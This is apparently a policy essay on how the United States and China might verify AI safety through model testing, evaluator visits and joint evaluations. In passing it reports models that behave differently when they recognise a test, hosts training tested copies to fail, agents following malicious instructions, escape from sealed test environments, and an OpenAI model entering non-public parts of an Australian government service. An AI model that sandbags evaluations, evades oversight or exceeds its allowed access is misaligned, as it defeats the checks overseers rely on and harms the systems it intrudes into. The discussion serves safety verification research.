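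As with the military talks, each side credits its own strength for the other's interest in talking about AI. Bessent has said that the United States can talk to China about AI because "we are in the lead". According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators say Washington wanted talks because it fears China is gaining the upper hand. The gap has narrowed. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year.

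### What a test can prove

Most of the proposals involve testing a model. An evaluator gives the model tasks or questions, often thousands of them by computer, and scores the answers. If the model helps to plan a biological attack, the evaluator has good evidence that it has a dangerous ability. A host can hardly fake such an ability, except by secretly passing the questions to a better model, and it would have little reason to do so unless it wanted to look strong.

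A clean result is much weaker evidence. Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 conversations. An evaluator who runs 1,000 independent tests will see nothing wrong with probability

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 37%

After 3,000 tests this falls to about 5%, and computers can run that many in a short visit. The main difficulty is that the calculation assumes the model behaves in the tests as it would in ordinary use. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the host could have trained the copy being tested to fail at dangerous tasks.

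Evaluators would also need a way to confirm which model they had tested. The host could help by letting them record a digital fingerprint of the model's file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluators could later check whether the company was running the same file without reading its contents, but they would need permission to return and would have to trust the machine that calculated the code.

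A fingerprint would still reveal nothing about other files, and a test shows only how one copy of one model behaved. The company could have a stronger model elsewhere. To look for undeclared models, inspectors would need something like a right to examine computing centres and account for what the chips there had been used for. That would be far more intrusive than anything the two governments have discussed.

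### Four forms of access

| Form | What the guest would see | What the host could hide | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign evaluators test a Chinese model in China | The model's answers, and perhaps its safeguards and test records | Other models, training methods and the model's file | Dangerous abilities or weak safeguards in that copy |
| Chinese specialists visit a US company | Staff, presentations and perhaps a demonstration | Nearly everything outside the programme | How the staff say they work, and how well they answer questions |
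| Both sides test an agreed model | The same model, and the other side's results | Its own secret models and its best tests | Whether the two teams measure the same thing |
| The two sides exchange test methods | Documents and explanations | Its results and any method it prefers to keep | How the other side says it tests |

Neither government has formally proposed any of these except the exchange of methods.

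Evaluators often do not need to go to China to test a Chinese model, because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the center's own servers, so DeepSeek did not have to admit anyone and could not choose the questions. The center reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models.

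A visit would be more useful before a model's release, because a developer cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, even if a foreign evaluator then finds a dangerous ability. But an unreleased model is also what a company most wants to keep from its competitors. The evaluators could work at a terminal that gave them the model's answers without access to its file, similar to the "managed access" that chemical plants use, but they would still learn how good the next Chinese model was going to be.

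**Visits by Chinese specialists to a US company** would be easier to arrange than military visits in one respect, since section 1201 covers only Defense Department laboratories, but the political obstacles look worse. In November the chief executive of Nvidia, the American AI chipmaker, resigned over a relationship with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, Ng and *The Straits Times* report. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said that its board had no reason to believe that secrets had leaked. An American company that invited Chinese engineers that month would have had to defend its decision. Chinese authorities have been nervous too, and in early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

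A day at a company would probably resemble Defense Secretary Cohen's visit to the air defence centre in Beijing. The guests would see real rooms without learning whether anything important happened in them. They could learn more by asking what went wrong in the last safety test, because an engineer who runs the tests every week can explain that and one who has memorised a presentation usually can't. The answers would still mostly be evidence about the people the guests met.

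**A joint test** has a precedent, though China was not involved. In November 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1, a downloadable model from the American company Meta. They learned, among other things, how much small differences in method could change the results. If Chinese and American teams tested a downloadable model together, each could run it in its own country and neither would need to reveal a secret.

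Suppose both teams test how often the same model complies with requests for help with cyberattacks, and the Americans find 8% while the Chinese find 20%. The difference has to come from chance or from how they test. They might have used different languages, or disagreed about what counts as help. Until they resolve this, Washington would find it hard to interpret a Chinese warning that some model is dangerous. Joint tests would therefore be useful preparation for the incident channel, although they would not reveal anything about either side's secret models.

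**Exchanging methods** is the least demanding of the four and has the most support. At the Brookings Institution in Washington on 6 October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). He suggested exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, how to test models that may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and how to build a sealed computing environment they cannot escape.

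Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing", in which the two sides would begin by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add more later. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

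Scientists from both countries had asked for more in July 2025, at a Shanghai meeting of the unofficial International Dialogues on AI Safety. They called for a body in which national AI safety authorities would share information about risks and standardise their evaluations. Chan thinks official talks matter more, because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top". The military record supports his view, since contacts with the PLA grew quickly after Xi ordered them.

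Sharing evaluation methods can be risky. A developer who knows exactly how a model will be tested can train it to pass. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen also contains a list of the steps that matter, and the techniques evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability could help a rival improve its own. American officers had a similar problem with their field manuals. General procedures, such as how to keep a model from escaping during a test, are probably the safest to exchange, because each country gains if the other does this well.

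### What each side already opens

China's downloadable models disclose a lot about their capabilities. Foreigners can measure how well a model performs, remove its safeguards to see what it can do without them, and repeat the tests as often as they like. The PLA has never let an American do anything comparable with one of its weapons. However, the download does not include the training data or the company's unreleased models, and the version the company runs online may be different.

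Chinese regulators already test many models before the public can use them. Developers of chatbots that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, in which political content matters a great deal. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes set up in 2025, acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It would be well suited to host a joint test, but it has no known right to bring foreigners into a Chinese company.

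The leading American companies keep the files of their best models secret, but two of them agreed in autumn 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. The update compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions.

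OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Resident evaluators can learn things that testing a single copy of a model would not show, such as whether a stronger model exists and whether staff follow the company's safety policy when they are busy. They can also come back the next day and ask why an answer has changed. Their work is much closer to inspection than to a visit, but the companies agreed to it by contract, and no treaty obliges them to continue.

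The two countries are therefore open about different things. An American can examine a Chinese model in detail without learning much about the company that made it. The American companies have opened their offices to a few outsiders, but a Chinese evaluator can't download their best models, and none of the four organisations that OpenAI chose is Chinese.

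## How far the military record predicts China's response on AI

A simple argument leads from the PLA's behaviour to a forecast about AI evaluators:

1. China resisted disclosure to the United States while it was the weaker military power.
2. China is behind at the frontier of AI.
3. AI laboratories are as sensitive as military sites.
4. China will therefore resist hosting American evaluators.

The forecast that China will refuse AI evaluators and laboratory visits is probably right for the next few years, but the argument for it is weak because each premise is only partly true. American officials and companies may well refuse such exchanges before China has to.

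### Where China is behind

PLA officers resisted American requests while China was weaker, but in the same years China accepted Russian inspectors and chemical weapons inspectors. What China stood to gain explains these decisions better than its strength does. If Americans asked to test a Chinese company's next model and offered nothing in return, they would be making the kind of request that the PLA turned down.

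How far China is behind in AI depends on the measure. According to China Daily, the gap in benchmark scores shrank to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. But these scores cover only models that outsiders can test, so they leave out anything either side is holding back.

The gap in chips is wider. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export limits, so he had a reason to say they were working. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

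A Chinese official who reasoned like the PLA would therefore let foreigners look at the models and keep them away from the computing centres.

### Open weights

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and examine how it works. In the military argument, doubt about the weaker side's capabilities protects it, and a company that publishes its weights gives up most of that protection. China is behind the United States in AI but more open in this respect, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

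The most likely reason is commercial. A company that trails its competitors can win users by giving its product away, an incentive that a missile force doesn't have. The Chinese government benefits too. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

The two explanations lead to different predictions if a Chinese developer ever takes a clear lead. If openness benefits whoever is stronger, the company should keep publishing its best models, but if it published them only to catch up, it will probably stop and start charging for them.

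Open weights also reveal little about computing capacity. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the learned numbers) and each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model with 40 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (4 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters but not the tokens it was trained on. Even if the company discloses both numbers, outsiders can't tell from them how many chips it has. Training would produce the same file in about ten days on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, or in about 100 days on 1,000 of those chips.

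The file also doesn't show whether the PLA is using a modified copy of the model. Military use may be the hardest thing to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, gives a fairly hopeful assessment of monitoring data centres but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

Foreigners can therefore learn a great deal about one model and very little about the resources behind it.

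### Companies and the party

Most leading AI developers are companies, which have reasons to let outsiders in that the PLA lacks. For example, a good report from a foreign evaluator could help a company sell its model abroad. Some Chinese companies have already made public promises about safety. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026), Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of international commitments made in Seoul in 2024, and others later joined a pledge organised by a Chinese industry body. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks but does not publish the results.

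The party can overrule any of these companies. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that listed six kinds of AI risk. The first was political security, and he warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership. Lee, who works for an American think tank focused on technological competition, concludes that Chinese developers usually worry more about politically sensitive content than about dangerous abilities.

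That would be a problem for a visit. An evaluator testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack could also ask it about June 1989, and its answer could embarrass the hosts. Missiles don't pose that risk when an officer shows Americans around a missile unit.

Whether a laboratory is as sensitive as a military base depends on how a visitor might use the visit. Seeing a laboratory is much less useful than seeing a base to someone planning an attack, and a model that is nearly ready will be on sale in a few weeks anyway. A laboratory visit may be more useful to a thief, because a large model, unlike a missile, can be carried out on a portable drive, and a visitor can remember a training method.

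### What Chinese officials and researchers have said

Chinese officials welcome talks on AI safety but reject American ideas for slowing AI down. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed a coordinated slowdown. Lee reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and that state media called it a "Cold War playbook". (Trump opposed it too, and said that China agreed with him.)

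Chinese officials have long suspected that the side in the lead proposes transparency rules that will keep it there. This suspicion matters for AI testing because some Americans want verification to police a slowdown. On 28 July leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) argues that verification technology would let both countries pace development without trusting each other. A Chinese official who thinks a slowdown is meant to keep the US ahead has little reason to want these tools.

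China's government has said very little about AI testing. Its public summary of the plans for the November talks left out the pre-release checks that Bessent wanted to discuss, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Chinese researchers go further. The fullest recent statement is *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from Tsinghua University. Xiao Qian recommends joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing. Qi Haotian, of Peking University, suggests that the two countries might one day share some of their methods for testing military AI, in a "limited and localized" way. Sun Chenghao, who is more cautious, thinks that nuclear weapons and other strategic forces are too sensitive for mutual transparency in the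 near term, and that the two governments should first build on principles they already accept rather than rush into military dialogue or technical cooperation. None of them proposes letting foreign evaluators into a Chinese company.

Qi also applies the old argument about strength to AI. He writes that better reconnaissance could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and the weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. The military record is probably a very good guide for this kind of AI, because an evaluator would be looking at part of the nuclear deterrent.

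On 24 November a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how to turn broad aims into claims that somebody can check. For example, "this model is safe" is too vague to check, but "this model refused 99% of these requests" is not. They say that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others, and that mutually acceptable arrangements will need more research and testing. Chinese scholars can evidently discuss AI verification in public with foreigners, whereas Chinese officers could not discuss the size of the nuclear arsenal, but the scholars don't have the authority to open a laboratory to visitors.

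### Five predictions

The military record supports five predictions through the end of 2028. Four apply only if something else happens first, and all the probabilities are rough judgements.

| Prediction | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No official American team tests an unreleased model inside a Chinese company before the incident channel has agreed procedures | 95% | Such a test takes place first |
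| If an official American delegation visits a Chinese developer, a senior figure leads the first visit and the host sets the programme | 80% | Working-level evaluators come first and choose their own tests |
| If the two sides negotiate paired visits, China first asks to see more in America than it offers at home | 60% | China's first proposal lists the same activities for both sites |
| If China gives foreigners a right to test unreleased models, a third country or an international body takes part | 70% | China grants the right to the United States alone |
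| If a Taiwan crisis as serious as that of August 2022 occurs, China cancels or postpones an AI meeting within two months | 75% | Scheduled meetings go ahead |

China and the United States have already begun to agree on channels and rules for AI before access. The two governments agreed on the incident channel in September. On 19 November, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Like the rules for ships and aircraft, this is a rule of conduct that requires no disclosure, and neither side can check that the other obeys it.

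The channel could work with very little disclosure too. Qi proposes using it to find out whether an anomaly is real and whether it is spreading, without assigning blame. A message would give the time, the affected sector, the steps taken to contain the problem, and how confident the sender was about its cause. OpenAI reported that during an internal exercise in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing could have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack, which is why the governments need to decide who will staff the channel and which incidents to report.

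If China accepted communication links on AI before it accepted inspectors, as the military record predicts, that would be little evidence about China in particular, because most rivals proceed in this order. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but admitted each other's inspectors to missile sites only after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

The military record suggests that AI visits would be senior-level and staged. PLA delegations cared about whom they would meet, while American delegations cared about what they would see. The first AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024, fit this pattern. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* points out that foreign ministry officials led the Chinese team, rather than technical experts. The main evidence against this prediction is the practical work that American and Chinese nuclear weapons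 scientists did together in the 1990s. AI engineers might do the same if their leaders let them.

In 1998 the PLA wanted more access to an American training centre than other countries got. But an American general had asked that year to fly in one of China's best fighters, so asking for a lot may just be how such negotiations start. In talks on AI, Chinese negotiators could also reasonably argue that China has already given its share by publishing the weights of its models. That would make it difficult to judge whether China was asking for more than it gave.

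**Multilateral formats.** On 16 November a journalist asked the foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. Chinese officials often make such statements, and they give up nothing by doing so while Washington rejects global rules. Their behaviour is less consistent, as the launch agreement with Russia and the refusal of audits in Wuhan showed.

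China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, even though diplomats, not soldiers, ran the talks. The AI dialogue is somewhat better protected because the trade teams handle it, and China would not lightly interrupt trade talks. The channel for reporting AI incidents is a bigger worry. Given how Chinese officials have treated American calls in past crises, there is perhaps an even chance that they would ignore an AI alert in the first days of a new crisis.

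If a Chinese company let American evaluators test an unreleased model, and neither the company nor Beijing got anything obvious in return, the PLA's behaviour would be a poor guide to China's response on AI. That would weaken the analogy more than any result in the table.

### A paired visit

Suppose the two governments want to try a modest exchange. Each sends six evaluators to a developer in the other country for three days. Each team tests a model that the host plans to release within two months. The evaluators work at a terminal, without access to the model's weights, and ask 3,000 questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also read the host's latest safety report and talk to two engineers who worked on it.

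Judging by the military visits, the plan would first be delayed by the need for permission. The Chinese company would need approval from high up in the party, and the American company would need a government willing to issue visas and defend the decision in Congress. Getting permission could easily take a year.

The next delay would be over who goes. The Chinese side might propose a vice-minister, a banquet and a presentation, with an afternoon for the evaluators. This is fairly easy to solve, since the vice-minister can open the visit and leave while the evaluators stay for the other two days.

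The choice of model would be much harder. The Chinese host would probably offer one that it had already released, which the Americans could have tested at home. The American host might then offer its public model. Each side could truthfully say that it had matched the other, but both teams would have learned little, as Defense Secretary William Cohen did at the air defence centre in Beijing.

Equal scope would help with this. The agreement could require both models to be at the same stage and give both teams the same hours, documents and interviews. China would find it harder to complain that Washington was singling it out, and neither host could substitute something trivial. But the visits would still differ in value. If the American model was clearly better, the Chinese team would learn more about what was possible, while the Americans might learn how much the export limits were holding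 China back.

A careful host would ask to see the test questions in advance. Americans who arranged military visits found that sending questions early got better answers, but sending them early for an AI test would ruin it, because the host could train the model to fail. The two sides could instead agree on the topics, show each other 100 sample questions and draw the rest by lot from a sealed set on the day of the test. Limiting the topics to cyberattacks and biology would also spare the Chinese host any questions about politics.

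Finally, one visit might take place without the other. If Chinese evaluators went to California in March and Washington announced an arms sale to Taiwan in April, the Americans could wait a long time for their own visit, as they did for the missile force commander's visit to Nebraska. Holding both visits on the same three days would remove this risk for the first exchange, but not for later ones.

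**A neutral venue** would keep guests out of both laboratories. The Oxford report suggests a data centre that both countries have verified, where computers could run agreed checks without revealing the private data they use. But each company would have to send its unreleased model to a building abroad, which is riskier than letting a guest sit at a terminal. Nobody has built such a centre, and the two sides would have to agree on its chips. Fudan University's analysis of the recent chip deals mentions Chinese worries about tampering and hidden back doors.

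**A third country** looks more promising. Singapore's AI safety institute, which took part in the joint test of Meta's model in 2024, could put the same questions to both models and tell both governments whether each model had passed. This is closest to the chemical inspections, which China has accepted for almost 30 years. Neither country would send anyone into the other's laboratory. That would reassure Washington, but China's specialists would learn nothing from the Americans. Technical knowledge may be the main thing China would want from a visit, so it would have less reason to take part.

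More ambitious plans would need far more access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run their own verification and would allow challenge inspections. These are modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which no state has yet used.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical tools for verification do not exist yet, but that inspectors in data centres could often take their place. This may work technically, but it would put foreigners in the computing centres, where China is furthest behind and so has most to hide.

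*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds that researchers have yet to examine many practical questions in detail. Even a failed attempt at a paired visit would answer a few of them.

### American refusal

If a plan like this fell through, the Americans would be about as likely as the Chinese to have stopped it. They would not need a new policy to do so. Anthropic already barred users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate, as Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on the company's behalf. A Chinese evaluator can't officially use the models Anthropic sells to the public, let alone an unreleased one.

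American officials mainly fear copying through "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House accused groups, mainly Chinese ones, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale". China's commerce ministry denied in July that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026). US intelligence agencies published a joint warning about distillation in September, which China's foreign ministry called a smear, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The 3,000 answers from a supervised test would probably be far too few to copy much, but an official who had just signed such a warning would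 be reluctant to make that case to Congress.

The White House is also wary of where talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The format China prefers is therefore the one Washington is most likely to reject. A paper on the website of Sandia, the weapons laboratory that once received a Chinese delegation, had already listed the role of the United Nations as a point of disagreement (*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international inspectorate for AI, but says it would probably consist of American allies without China, partly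 because they fear Chinese espionage.

Americans who favour talks sometimes give Beijing a reason to avoid them. In July, former officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They were presumably trying to persuade American sceptics, but PLA officers have long suspected that the purpose of exchanges is to gather this kind of information. ChinaFile summarises the sceptics' view that Beijing has a long history of dissembling in military talks and arms control, and would use an AI dialogue mostly to complain about export controls. ChinaFile accepts that they may be right.

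American caution also fits poorly with the theory that openness suits the strong. The United States is ahead in AI, yet its companies keep their best models secret and its government worries about visitors. A country that is ahead in something easy to copy has good reasons for secrecy, largely apart from any wish to deter rivals by keeping them in doubt. The US government acted on those reasons in 1999, when it ended the exchanges between nuclear weapons laboratories. American companies are careful even with each other. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close this year to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models, but did not conclude the agreement.
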